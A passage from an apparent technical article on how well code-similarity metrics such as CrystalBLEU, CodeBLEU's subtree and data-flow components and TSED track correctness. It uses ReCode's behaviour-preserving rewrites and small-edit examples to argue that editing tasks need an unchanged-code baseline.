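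The separate comparison with test results supports their warning. CrystalBLEU had the lowest average correlation with correctness of all nine scores (tau = 0.26), although it agreed with the CoNaLa ratings better than BLEU and CodeBLEU did. Leaving out common sequences helps to recognise two programs for the same task, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of two attempts works, because both already resemble the reference.

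For code completion, CrystalBLEU keeps an advantage that BLEU also has: it can compare fragments and partly wrong code without parsing them.

### Rewrites that keep the behaviour

Another way to test the two structural parts is to rewrite a program without changing what it does. A measure of correctness should give every such rewrite the full score. *ReCode* (2022) reports these measurements for HumanEval and MBPP. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives shares of 77% and 89% for scores above 0.9. These figures already appeared in *ReCode*, so they describe the same experiment.

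The benchmark used 12 kinds of rewrite on the code in its prompts, each of which contained the first half of a reference solution. The table groups together the kinds that received the same scores:

| Rewrite | Subtree, HumanEval | Data flow, HumanEval | Subtree, MBPP | Data flow, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inserting dead code | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| switching `for` and `while` loops | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
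| turning docstrings into comments | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| swapping operands | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| renaming a variable (3 kinds) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| changing indentation or line breaks (5 kinds) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The overall shares are high largely because of the last row. Five of the 12 kinds change only the layout of the code, which the syntax tree leaves out. Without these five, the average subtree score is 0.93 on HumanEval and 0.86 on MBPP.

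Swapping operands, as in changing `a < b` to `b > a`, doesn't affect the subtree score when both sides are plain variables. But when `n > 0` becomes `0 < n`, a number and a name change places in the tree, and every subtree containing the comparison fails to match. The data-flow score stays the same because the same variables still feed into the same results.

Each part therefore makes up for some of the other's errors. The data-flow score stays at 1.00 for the comments and the swapped operands, while the subtree score falls. Neither part handles dead code well. Dead code gets a data-flow score of 0.67 on MBPP, far below the 1.00 for the small minus candidate, which computes the wrong result.

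*ReCode* used the scores to support its claim that its rewrites were sound, not to evaluate CodeBLEU. Five programmers also judged 150 pairs of original and altered prompts, including prompts with typing errors and paraphrases. For 90% of the pairs, most of the programmers said the meaning was exactly the same. According to the paper, this human check is generally more reliable than the automatic scores.

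The experiment has no rewrites that deliberately break the code, so it can measure how much a structural score penalises harmless changes, but not how often the score misses harmful ones.

### Small edits to long programs

In many tasks, a model changes existing code instead of writing new code. In automated code review, for example, a model receives a function and a reviewer's comment and must revise the function. The reference is the developer's revision. Most of the function stays the same, so nearly any answer resembles the reference.

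Take the earlier example of a function with twenty lines of the form `s = x + y` and a return statement. Suppose the reviewer asks for one of the sums to be `x + 2`, and the reference makes only that change. Here are three possible answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Subtree score | TSED |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes the change exactly | yes | 65/65 = 1.00 | 129/129 = 1.00 |
| makes the change as `(x + 2)` | yes | 60/65 = 0.92 | 129/130 = 0.99 |
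| returns the function unchanged | no | 59/65 = 0.91 | 128/129 = 0.99 |

A model that returns the function unchanged gets almost the same score as one that makes the change the reviewer asked for and adds a pair of parentheses. If the reviewer had asked for `x - y`, the unchanged function would have received full marks on both measures.

The bug-fixing systems in the 2020 validation earned high scores for poor repairs in the same way. A system can also earn much of its score on the HearthStone classes by reproducing their outline, because nearly all of them have a constructor and one other method. RUBY gave both systems about 86 out of 100, but programmers rated them between 65 and 69.

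A high score on an editing task therefore needs a baseline, and the simplest is the score of the original code with no changes. If that is 0.91, a model's average of 0.92 is very weak evidence that it can make the edits, though the same score might be impressive for a program written from a description.

Comparing only the changed region gives the edit more weight. In the example, the reference replaces the subtree of `x + y` with that of `x + 2`, so the missing edit is easy to detect because the unchanged answer lacks the new subtree. But this comparison can miss damage elsewhere, since a model may make the requested change and break another line. A scorer for edits therefore has to check both the code that should change and the code that should stay the same.
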